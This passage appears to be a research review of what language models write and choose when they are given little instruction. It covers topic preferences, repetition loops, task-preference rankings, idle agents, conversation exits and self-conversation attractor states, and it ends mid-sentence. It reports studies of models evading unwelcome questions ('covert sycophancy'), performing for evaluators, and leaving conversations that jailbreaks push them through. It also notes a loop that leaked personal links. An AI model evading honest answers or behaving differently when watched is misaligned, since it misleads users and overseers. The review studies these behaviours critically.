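| Family | Distinctive subjects | Mathematics and programming together | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Programming (27.1%), mathematics (24.6%) | 51.7% | 68.2% |
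| DeepSeek | Religion (4.6%) | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| Llama | Literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) | Lowest of the four | 27.6% |
| Qwen | Multiple-choice exam questions | 22.7% | 35.7% |

A subject can be distinctive of a model family even if the family rarely writes about it. DeepSeek wrote about religion in only about one text in 22, but GPT-OSS did so in fewer than one in 2,000. The families also differed within subjects. In mathematics, GPT-OSS most often wrote about number theory, while the others favoured algebra, often basic arithmetic or simple polynomials.

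Claude Opus 4.5 rated the difficulty of the mathematics and programming texts. It was told to rate competition-style problems as "expert", alongside graduate-level work. This raises the ratings of GPT-OSS, which tends to write in the style of programming contests, even if some of its problems are easy. Gemini 2.5 Flash, rating the same kinds of text, also rated GPT-OSS's material as the most advanced, but its ratings showed smaller gaps between model families.

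### How often a subject appears and how well a model knows it

Kwon and Zou warn that how often a model writes about a subject is not a reliable guide to its skill in it. Law, for example, made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts, the lowest share of any model family, but they say GPT-OSS is not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. They give no scores to support this, and the paper they cite introduced the LegalBench tests in 2023, two years before GPT-OSS was released.

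The distinction is sound, although the example is weak. The share of texts about law estimates P(law), while a legal test estimates P(correct answer | legal question). A model could write about law once in a thousand texts and still answer every legal question correctly, because the question supplies the topic. Together AI's summary of the study gives a better reason to separate the two. The families had very different preferences, although Kwon and Zou had expected them to write about similar subjects because all of them were broadly competitive in mathematics, programming and general tasks.

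This doesn't contradict the cipher experiments of McCoy and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did better on tasks that were common in Internet text. They estimated how common each task was from a large collection of text. The subjects a chat model writes about after further training are a much less direct measure of the text it learned from.

### Texts that get stuck

Some texts ended in loops. Kwon and Zou call a text degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters repeats at least five times in a row and the repetition makes up at least 5% of the output. By this definition, 6.8% of all texts were degenerate. The rate was 1.9% for DeepSeek and 10.3% for Qwen. They cut off each degenerate text where the loop began before labelling its subject.

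More than 96% of the loops continued until the text reached its maximum length. If a model had a 5% chance of breaking out after each repetition, half its loops would end within 14 repetitions, so the real chance must usually have been much lower. This fits with how models tend to continue patterns already in their context. The maximum length affects how often loops occur. In GPT-OSS, loops began after about 6,900 characters on average, so a shorter limit would have prevented many of them.

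The families also repeated different things. GPT-OSS mostly repeated short pieces of formatting, such as the markers around a code block. Qwen's repeated phrases averaged 250 characters and were sometimes polite closing remarks. Phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's. One DeepSeek text repeated a mathematics problem and its solution in a data format that labelled the speakers "human" and "gpt". Kwon and Zou could not tell whether the model had memorised a training example or made one up.

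Loops can also expose private information. Most of the links to personal accounts in these texts did not work, but one Llama text contained Facebook and Instagram links that still worked in January 2026. It is hard to tell from one case how often this happens, but a developer would want to know about it and would be unlikely to find it with a benchmark that scores only answers.

### How robust are the differences?

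The main differences are too large to be due to chance. The two GPT-OSS models produced about 32,000 texts, so the standard error on a share of 27.1% is about a quarter of a percentage point. Errors are more likely to come from the labels and the openings.

GPT-OSS-120B labelled the texts from every model family, including its own. If it overused the mathematics label for all texts, that category would have risen for every family, but overusing it only for its own texts could explain why GPT-OSS stood out. To check, Kwon and Zou had Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash relabel 32,768 texts. All three labellers agreed on 63% of them, and each pair agreed on 71% to 75%. Many disagreements were between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology. Each labeller classed more than half of GPT-OSS's texts as mathematics or programming.

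These checks show that the labellers agree on the broad pattern but don't establish how accurate the labels are. Kwon and Zou tried labelling about 100 texts by hand and found human labelling costly and unreliable for such a wide range of subjects. They also looked over about 200 of GPT-OSS-120B's labels and judged them good enough, but didn't measure the error rate.

They randomly divided each style's six openings into two groups of three, ten times, and compared the subjects that followed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, averaged 0.064, so the choice of opening within a style mattered little.

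The choice of style mattered more. Mathematics and programming ranked near the top after conversational openings, announcements of reasoning and punctuation, while the beginnings of articles led to more medicine and biology. Bayes' rule shows why an opening can favour a subject without naming one:

$$P(\text{topic} \mid \text{opening}) \propto P(\text{opening} \mid \text{topic}) \, P(\text{topic})$$

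Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of a model's documents are about programming and 5% are about medicine. If medical documents begin with "This study analyzes" ten times as often as programming documents do, then a document with that opening is 2.5 times as likely to be about medicine as about programming. An opening like this favors some subjects over others even though it names none.

The reported share for each subject therefore depends on the mixture of openings. Medicine would have had a larger share if more of the openings had sounded like research articles. Together AI overstates its findings when it claims that the same patterns appeared however the researchers varied the prompts. The comparison between model families is more reliable than the exact percentages, because every family received the same mixture of openings.

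The differences were also consistent enough to identify a text's source. A simple classifier, trained on numerical summaries of the texts' meaning, identified the right family for 80.4% of new texts and the right model for 49.6%, compared with about 6% for random guessing among the sixteen models. Most mistakes were between closely related models, such as the two sizes of GPT-OSS.

### Should the chat template stay?

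Kwon and Zou removed the template because chat models given a template and a vague opening often asked what the user wanted. One reply to "Let's think step by step." was "What would you like to think through step by step?" This is a sensible answer to an incomplete request and shows a real tendency of the assistant, but it doesn't show which subject the model would have chosen.

An appendix to the study tests the template's effect more directly. Fourteen models each wrote 50 responses to "Write a metaphor about time." With the template, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. This result supports the claim that templates narrow a model's output. But the test used only one prompt, which supplied both a topic and a task, so it does not show how much templates change the choice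 of subject after the 36 openings.

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found the same narrowing on a wider range of tasks. It compared five chat models with and without their templates on nine tasks, and output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the average difference in meaning between completions of the same story, from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones recovered little of the variety, and output was narrower even with plain user and assistant labels than with a bare instruction.

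More variety does not show that a model is closer to its natural state, because confused answers also vary. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one model on the same data in several formats and found that using the training format mattered for following precise instructions and solving math word problems, but made little difference on tests of knowledge.

Removing the template doesn't turn a chat model back into a base model, because alignment training has changed the weights and still affects every token the model writes. Together AI therefore overstates what the method shows when it describes it as a glimpse of what a model learned "before alignment and prompting take over". The polite phrases in Qwen's and GPT-OSS's loops look like traces of alignment training.

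*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared stories written by five pairs of base and chat models. Each model continued the first 20 tokens of stories by people, up to 50 times for each of 53 writing prompts. The chat models wrote less varied stories than their base models even when neither was given a chat template. Adding the template usually reduced variety further. In two model families with released versions from each stage of training, variety fell most during the stage that trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Most of what a chat model writes without a template may therefore still depend on its later training.

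### The case of GPT-OSS

The objection to removing the template is strongest for GPT-OSS. OpenAI trained these models on a format called harmony, which marks who is speaking and separates private reasoning from the final answer. OpenAI says in its guide to the format that the models should not be used without it, "as it will not work correctly". OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* adds that prompts in the wrong format can cause errors that build on one another.

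*What GPT-OSS20b Outputs Tell Us About Its Training and Behavior* describes an informal experiment in which Abed K gave the smaller GPT-OSS model single words without the harmony format. "Pasta" led to code for a graphical interface, and "Spirit" led to Java code for a game. Each prompt supplied a topic, but the model didn't write about it. Abed K analysed only ten texts, too few to show how often this happens. If it is common, GPT-OSS's tendency to write about programming may partly reflect a failure to use the prompt rather than a preference that appears when no topic is given.

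The preference for technical subjects could still come from the training data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that pretraining focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge, and that later training used problems from coding, mathematics and science. Since technical material was prominent at both stages, the generated texts alone can't show which stage mattered more. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes so many exam questions because its developers trained it on many of them. This is plausible because developers now widely prepare models for multiple-choice tests, but Kwon and Zou had no access to Qwen's training data.

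OpenAI's warning does not apply equally to every chat model. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that adding the chat template lowered all six tested models' accuracy on a sample of 200 math questions, usually substantially. Each prompt included a solved example, which may have made the task clear enough without a template. A chat model can do useful work without its template, so we can't dismiss everything it writes that way as a malfunction.

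### Which condition is the model's own?

An evaluator can also keep part of the chat template but leave out the topic. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 chat models only the markers that come before a user's message, and the models wrote the user's message themselves. Over half of the larger model's messages asked for information, and the rest included requests for creative writing, advice, plans and mathematics. This mixture looks much more like ordinary chatbot use than the stories and philosophy that Kwon and Zou collected from later Llama models, though the two studies used different categories and model versions.

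Xu and colleagues wanted training data, but both studies left out the topic, and the models wrote all the text after the opening. The markers alone, which signal the start of a user's turn, were enough to make the Llama 3 models produce questions. A chat model has no single distribution of topics that appears once an experimenter removes enough of the prompt.

Tests of an assistant as most people use it should include the chat template, because the template is part of the deployment distribution and of the model's later training. If the model responds by asking what the user wants, that question is a result to record. An evaluator who wants to see which subject the model chooses could ask for a text about anything, although that instruction would give the model a task. Testing without the template shows what the same weights produce in a less usual condition. This still matters for open models,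 because anyone who downloads one can leave the template out, and private information that appears only then is still exposed.

An empty prompt is closest to the training of base models, which learned to begin documents in much the same way, but Kwon and Zou didn't test any base models. Researchers could run their 36 openings on matching base and chat models, and on the chat models again with their templates. Comparing the results would help show whether a preference such as Llama's for literature came from pretraining, later training or the missing template.

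## What does a model choose when it is free to choose?

GPT-OSS writes about programming more often than other models do when it isn't given a topic, but this doesn't show that it would choose a programming task over another task. To find out what a model prefers, researchers offer it options many times and record its choices. In this work, a preference is a stable tendency to choose one kind of thing over another, whether or not the model has feelings. A single output stating that the model likes poetry is poor evidence of a preference, since rewording the question might produce the opposite answer.

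In most of these experiments, the distribution consists of options that researchers wrote or selected, plus the accompanying instructions. Users seldom let a chat model pick between two requests, so the results show what a model tends to choose under unusual conditions.

### From choices to a ranking

Researchers usually turn choices into a ranking with a statistical formula called the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each option a score θ, and the chance of choosing option i over option j is

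$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

Suppose a language model picks explaining a concept over fixing a computer in 75 of 100 trials, and picks fixing a computer over recommending a product equally often. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so the formula predicts odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, for explaining over recommending. Many papers convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 points.

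The formula produces a ranking even when the choices are inconsistent. Suppose explaining actually beats recommending in only 40 of 100 trials. The choices now form a cycle, in which each task beats one of the others and loses to the third. The best-fitting scores still rank explaining first and recommending last, but they describe the choices badly:

| Invented example | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
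| Explaining over fixing | 75% | 55% |
| Fixing over recommending | 75% | 55% |
| Explaining over recommending | 40% | 60% |

The order of the options can also distort the result. Suppose being listed first adds 200 Elo points to a task's score. The model would then choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 76% of the time. If it also preferred one task by 3 to 1, it would choose that task 90% of the time when it was listed first and 49% when it was listed second. Randomising the order gives an average of about 70%, which shows the right favourite but understates the true preference of 75%. Adding a term for position to the formula corrects this.

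### Does one ranking fit?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a single ranking to the choices of seven models in each of four areas: religions, animals, countries and policies. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of choices left out of the fitting, and at least 89% in every case.

A ranking can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a systematic inconsistency. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests seven open models for such inconsistencies. The models compared every pair of items within four sets of 50, in both orders and four wordings. The sets were jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes.

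The test relies on strong stochastic transitivity. If choices come from a single set of scores plus independent random noise, and A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, then A should beat C at least 75% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found that the models broke this rule more often and by larger amounts than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

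Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers mix several consistent rankings. Suppose a model uses the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. A then beats B in two of the three orders, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so the combined answers form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B and 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. On jokes, it was 3.1 for Gemma 4.

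Chawla and colleagues describe a model as a collection of perspectives inherited from the many people who wrote its training text and rated its answers. But OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings for city populations, where there is a right answer, so several rankings don't have to reflect several sets of values. A model could switch between rules of thumb, such as how famous a city is and which state it is in. The highest counts are also uncertain, because the method became less reliable at five rankings in tests on artificial data. The researchers claim only that the models behave as if they had these rankings, not that they have found the rankings inside the network.

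### Doing the task it picked

A model can name a favourite without consequence, and its answer may not predict how it behaves elsewhere. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) report that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. They also cite research in which models stated nearly identical values but often acted differently.

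Their own experiments required 20 models from ten providers to do the tasks they chose. Each model named its choice on the first line and then started work. In one experiment, the models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as converting 40 temperatures or 80. Half the tasks were tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, and half were creative, like inventing metaphors.

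When tedious and less tedious tasks required equally long outputs, the models usually chose the short version more often for the tedious ones. This gap grew with capability, a trend that was clear among nine models that always reason before answering and less clear among nine that don't. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "tedium aversion". They measured effort in tokens and acknowledge that this may be too simple. The models might instead be avoiding mistakes, because a long sorting task has more room for clear errors than a long list of metaphors.

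In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions in the pool, 180 were ones people had written for Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, which a language model had designed to prompt the kind of text models produce when free to write anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, often by hundreds of Elo points. Among the human questions, models favoured explaining concepts and troubleshooting over recommending products and making ethical judgments.

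The preference for leisure may partly be a preference for polished prose. A language model wrote all the leisure questions and people wrote all the others, and Wang and colleagues found separately that models prefer well-written questions. People could test this by rewriting the leisure questions in the style of ordinary Quora posts.

Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The average effect was 310 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question only about 14% of the time over an otherwise identical question at the comparison level. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids the subject instead of flattering the user. However, the labels came from the models themselves, which agreed only moderately about which questions had this feature. The experiment also let models pick another question to answer, which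 they can't do in ordinary use, so we can't infer from this result how often a model would evade a question it was asked.

In the third experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. They tended to choose professional, scientific and technical work over real estate and retail. Models agreed less about these tasks than about questions. The correlation between two models' rankings was typically 0.5 to 0.6 for tasks, compared with 0.79 for questions.

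These results partly replicate *Utility Engineering* (2025), in which Mazeika and colleagues reported that more capable models chose more consistently between imagined outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. Wang and colleagues found the same for questions, where cycles became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). When they excluded models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for professional tasks, and the second figure is too weak to distinguish from chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a model that follows position is inconsistent whatever the cause. Those figures suit someone who needs reliable choices, but the filtered ones are better evidence about whether more capable models have more consistent preferences among tasks.

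Wang and colleagues also argue that many of these preferences are emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For instance, AI companies want models that will do tedious work, and have no obvious reason to discourage work on real estate. The argument is suggestive, but undisclosed training could still be an indirect cause. Wang and colleagues also had no matching base models, so they could not test which preferences were already present after pretraining.

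Evaluation awareness could also have affected the choices. Wang and colleagues reply that the models actually had to do the work and that most of the choices had no obviously right answer, which makes it harder for a model to perform for the evaluator.

### Liking what an assistant should like

Training is a more obvious explanation for some results from Anthropic, which has tested the task preferences of its Claude models since Claude Opus 4 in 2025. It publishes the results in the system cards that accompany new models, including the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of that card's section on these tests, Anthropic had models choose between pairs drawn from 3,600 synthetic tasks. The best predictors of a model's choices were how helpful, harmless and difficult the tasks were. Mythos Preview's choices tracked difficulty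 more closely than any other model's. It was also the first model with a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that leave room to explore independently.

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and harmless, so these choices may show only that Claude has learned what an assistant should like. This objection matters little for predicting behaviour, because a trained preference can still affect what the model does. It matters much more to anyone who treats the choices as evidence about the model's welfare. The preference for difficulty looks less like something an assistant is supposed to have, though training on hard problems might also have produced it.

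Anthropic also tests what models choose when their supposed interests conflict with being helpful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that the model chose measures for its welfare over helpfulness less often than most earlier models. The measures it most often chose over helpfulness were about information, such as being told about its harmful mistakes and being consulted about versions of itself without safeguards. In interviews, its most frequent concern was whether its reports were valid, and it often remarked that it might answer positively only because of its training. It may have learned to express this doubt too, so the remark doesn't show how far to trust its other answers. A later card covers Mythos 5.2, and thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* found few surprises in its welfare assessment.

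### Agents with nothing to do

An experimenter who writes a list of options has already decided much of what a model can prefer. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents no list and no task. Each agent could save notes in a memory and send messages to a human operator, who normally spoke only when an agent asked something. Whenever an agent finished a response, the software started it again with its full history and its closing note to itself. Six models each completed three runs of ten such cycles, and their behaviour fell into three patterns:

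| Pattern | What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic production | Set itself a project and worked through it | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Methodological self-inquiry | Ran experiments on its own behaviour | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Recursive conceptualization | Built philosophical theories of its own nature | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

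One o3 agent began with ant colonies, which find good routes by following scent trails. It designed an algorithm with "negative" scents to mark bad routes, wrote a simulation it couldn't run, and found four bugs by working through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its notes. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced, and moved on to theories of consciousness.

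GPT-5, o3 and Opus each followed one pattern in all three runs, but three runs is a small sample. A model that followed a pattern only 60% of the time would still do so three times in a row in 22% of such experiments. Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, at which a model tends to behave similarly from run to run. Low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, since Grok ran at zero and showed all three patterns. The study was exploratory, and the categories came from the same 18 runs that they describe.

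The instructions are a bigger problem. They told every agent that it was "designed for continuous exploration", existed in cycles and had persistent memories. An agent with this prompt and no tools except memory and messages has little to write about besides ideas and itself. The operator also influenced the runs. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to see what emerges when an agent has freedom. The agent then chose "emergence" as its first subject.

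Szeider gave all six models the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophised. But they may well explain why so many agents studied themselves, and another prompt could bring out different contrasts between models.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with 20 models, telling them that they had free time. In one setting they asked each model for 20 essays, and in another they gave the models tools. A labelling model classed 84% of the essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. Kwon and Zou, by contrast, found large differences between model families when they used near-empty prompts. The essays may have been more uniform because an invitation to write freely elicits a particular kind of essay.

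With a command line and web access, the models behaved less alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These results don't closely match Szeider's, in which the Opus agents all turned to philosophy and the GPT-5 agents to projects. The models were also newer, so the tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, an agent that can draw a fractal has more options than one that can only take notes, and we can't infer a model's preferences from either setting alone.

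### Leaving the conversation

A Bradley–Terry ranking has no zero point, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. The ranking therefore can't show whether a model would rather do neither task. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) gave models that option by letting them end the conversation, which they call "bailing". A model could call a tool, write a set phrase or answer an inserted question about whether it wanted to leave.

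Ensign and colleagues had three open models continue real conversations that people had held with ChatGPT or similar systems. The share of conversations that a model left ranged from 0.28% to 32%, depending on the model, the method and the source of the conversations. These figures are probably too high. Another model had written the assistant's earlier turns, and tests on separate prompts suggested that this could raise the rate up to fourfold. In the method that inserted a question into the conversation, about 22% of the exits were also false positives. They therefore estimated a real rate of 0.06% to 7%.

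Models often left after a supplied refusal that GPT-4 had written, although GPT-4 itself left much less often, and the researchers could not explain why. Supplying earlier turns from GPT-3.5 had a similar effect even though its answers varied, so the wording of one refusal isn't the full explanation.

The researchers examined 8,319 conversations that Qwen2.5-7B had left to learn what prompted the exits. Harmful requests and abuse were common reasons, as expected. The model also left when users correctly pointed out its mistakes or insisted on playing the assistant, and when the content was disgusting. The researchers used these cases to build BailBench, a set of single-message prompts in 163 categories. The median rate of leaving was 1.7% for OpenAI's models, 2.2% for Anthropic's and 3.9% for open models. The rates varied considerably with the wording of the exit option, and results from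 the inserted question could also depend on whether "continue" or "leave" came first.

Ensign and colleagues argue that leaving a conversation is distinct from refusing, because in up to 13% of the real conversations a model left without a corresponding refusal. In their tests, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, made two Qwen models refuse less but often leave more. On BailBench, the rate of leaving without refusing rose from at most 2% to as much as 34%. Editing a model's weights to suppress refusals also raised this rate, though only for some models and exit methods.

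For the tool and the set phrase, these figures are approximations. A model that calls the exit tool may write nothing else, so there is no way to tell whether it would have refused. The researchers measured refusals without an exit option and multiplied the chance of not refusing by the chance of leaving. If a model refuses a prompt half the time and leaves half the time, the estimate is 25%, but the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

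Exits in a commercial product also depend on the company's rules. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a tool for ending conversations but told it to use the tool only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning, and never when someone might be at risk of suicide. Microsoft's Bing Chat could also end conversations, partly because it was instructed to stop responding during confrontations. Counting exits in either product would therefore measure both how the model follows these rules and any tendency of its own to leave.

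### From choices to welfare

None of these researchers treats a choice as proof of inner experience. Wang and colleagues use "preference" descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences or moral status. Ensign and colleagues are unsure whether consent makes sense for a language model, but suggest an exit option in case some models matter morally. In *Model Welfare*, a summary of its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it takes the possibility of welfare seriously but remains deeply uncertain. The company put slightly more trust in that model's answers because they were less formulaic, harder to sway with leading questions and correlated with internal signs of emotion concepts.

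Other researchers look inside the network for what produces these choices. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict two models' fitted task scores from their activations, then tested whether shifting those activations changed the models' choices. An internal signal that controls choices would be better evidence of a preference than a ranking alone, but such a signal could exist in a system that feels nothing.

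Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for his agents' reflections on themselves is their training on human writing. He also had all six models rate the experience behind every run from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). For each rating, he continued the agent's history with the rating model and asked it to assess itself. GPT-5 rated its own runs 1.0 on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same runs 7.3.

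## What happens when models talk to themselves or to each other?

When two copies of a chat model talk with few instructions, the conversation often settles into a pattern that depends on the model. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tended to discuss consciousness and then cosmic unity, while copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 designed procedures and software. These tendencies are real, but few users create the conditions that produce them, and researchers disagree about the cause.

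### How a self-conversation works

The experimenter starts two copies of a model, usually with a plain system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant." The first copy receives an opening message inviting it to talk about anything. Software then passes each copy's replies to the other. Each copy sees its own messages in the assistant role and the other's in the user role. In one common version, the second copy never sees the opening message.

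After a few exchanges, the model has written almost all the text in both copies' contexts. The conversation is then on distribution in the self-generated sense, but less so in the training and deployment senses, because users seldom write like assistants. Human users also raise objections, change the subject and eventually leave. Nothing outside the conversation interrupts the copies, and the software usually keeps them replying for a fixed number of turns.

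### What would show an attractor state

A conversation has reached an attractor state, and not just a strange ending, if conversations with different openings converge on the same pattern and return to it after someone disturbs them, for instance by changing the subject.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured convergence in chains of texts. They gave a model a human-written text and asked it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. A fresh copy of the model then received only the resulting text and the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran 20 starting texts through six models, five times each, and scored the outputs for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length.

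For each property, they fitted a line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

$$x_{\text{end}} = I + s\,x_{\text{start}}$$

If the slope s is between 0 and 1, running the chain again and again brings every text closer to the point

$$x^* = \frac{I}{1-s}$$

Perez and colleagues call x* the attractor's position and 1 − s its strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that positivity runs from −1 to 1, I is 0.3 and s is 0.4. The attractor is then at 0.5. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 would reach 0.1 after one chain, 0.34 after two and 0.44 after three. A cheerful text that starts at 1 would fall to 0.7, 0.58 and 0.53 over the same three chains.

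Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor. Attraction was strongest when the models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. A further experiment varied only how much freedom the instructions allowed, and it confirmed that attraction is stronger in more open-ended tasks. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and its scores quickly fell towards zero.

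In chains where the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but after nine steps Llama's were much less toxic. An evaluator who tested only single replies might have chosen the wrong model for a system that reuses its own text.

The strength score measures how little the end of a chain depends on its start, so a high score doesn't guarantee that all chains end alike. With two of the Llama models, the texts split into two clusters by positivity. A single position used to summarize two such clusters can fall between them, where hardly any texts end up.

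### Claude and "spiritual bliss"

The best-known case comes from Claude Opus 4's 2025 system card. Anthropic connected two copies of the model in 200 conversations of 30 turns, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom." In 90% to 100% of interactions, the copies soon discussed consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank space. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

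Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and said that it had emerged without intentional training. In the card, Anthropic reported that 90% to 100% of conversations turned to the subject of consciousness and that "most" reached the spiritual ending. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) overstates this by applying "upward of 90%" to the whole progression.

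The ending also depended on the rule that both copies keep talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically had not reached the spiritual stage.

Some conversations reached the same state from very different beginnings. In automated tests that gave Opus 4 specific tasks or roles, including harmful ones, about 13% of interactions entered this state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a hidden criminal network and ended in short lines of Buddhist-sounding verse. These tests are better evidence of an attractor than the free conversations are, because the opening messages in the free conversations all invited much the same kind of talk.

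Similar conversations seem to have been rare in ordinary use. Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between real users and an intermediate version of Opus 4, and found signs of extreme happiness or joy in 1,787 of them. About 69 of those (3.87%, or 0.03% of the whole sample) were in a cluster about philosophical exploration of consciousness. The screen was designed to detect expressed emotion and would have missed bliss-like conversations without it, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, though they differ by a factor of thousands.

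Later Claude models end their conversations differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the tests in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, gives approximate figures for 200 conversations per model, again of 30 turns:

| Model | Most common topic | Notable ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness (72%) | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness (35%) | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given | Bliss (32%) |
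| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself (50%) | Single emoji (65%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Not given | Single emoji (66%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity (46%) | Single emoji (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to end (55%) |

The bliss ending disappeared starting with the 4.5 models. Mythos Preview usually stayed coherent to the end, with both copies explaining why they found it hard to stop. The 35% for Opus 4 is compatible with the earlier 90% to 100%, because a conversation can explore consciousness without having it as its main topic, and the opening messages also differed. So the rate depends heavily on the wording and the method of counting, even for one model and one type of experiment.

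### Do other models have their own endings?

In an informal experiment in early 2026, an AI researcher had a wide range of models talk to themselves. Each conversation used one of five open-ended prompts and ran for 30 turns. Most models had their own way of ending, which was roughly consistent across the prompts. GPT-5.2 built elaborate systems, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast produced strings of invented words, and some open models ended up writing only punctuation marks. However, all five prompts offered the models freedom or invited them to explore, and a reader suspected that the prompts' tone encouraged effusive talk.

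The researcher then tried to keep GPT-5.2 away from its usual ending. A conversation about climbing began normally and finished in an endless loop. When a system prompt forbade the usual system-building, the copies still produced a branching decision procedure by turn 22. When the researcher combined the ban with the climbing topic, three runs stayed on climbing but became highly technical discussions of how one failure leads to another. These results suggest a persistent tendency, but they don't show that the model returns to it after a disturbance, because the topic and the ban were in place from the start.

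Conversations with the same model can also end in more than one way. Someone who ran about 30 self-conversations with GPT-4o found that most ended in repetitive bullet points, often about AI and future technology. Another person connected GPT-4o to a mystical persona that had developed in earlier chats, and the model soon wrote in the same mystical style. The person who reported this said that such personas are hard to produce in a test but reliably lead to this ending once present.

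A single odd transcript is easy to over-interpret. A researcher saw a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 announce, in one conversation only, that it had been the human facilitator all along. A reader pointed out that the message began with a label that normally marks a user's turn, so the model may have started writing the user's side of the dialogue.

### When different models debate

Ko and Geiping studied conversations more systematically, using 20 controversial topics such as the death penalty, school uniforms and tuition-free college. In each debate, one agent received reasons to support a position, the other received reasons to oppose it, and they exchanged views for 20 turns. The two agents ran on the same model in "self-play" and on different models in "mixed play". Seven models took part in both, and Claude Opus 4.5 took part in shorter self-play debates.

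A separate program turned each message into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Ko and Geiping subtracted the average for each topic, so the remaining differences reflected how the models wrote and argued more than the topic itself. In self-play, conversations started close together and then moved into regions typical of each model. This also happened when both agents had a neutral role. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions.

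The paper's main measure of separation is weaker evidence than it appears. For each model, it divides d², the average squared distance between its endpoints and those of the nearest other model, by W, the average squared distance of its own endpoints from their centre. Ko and Geiping treat scores above one as a sign of separation, and every model scored above one. But the score can be rewritten as

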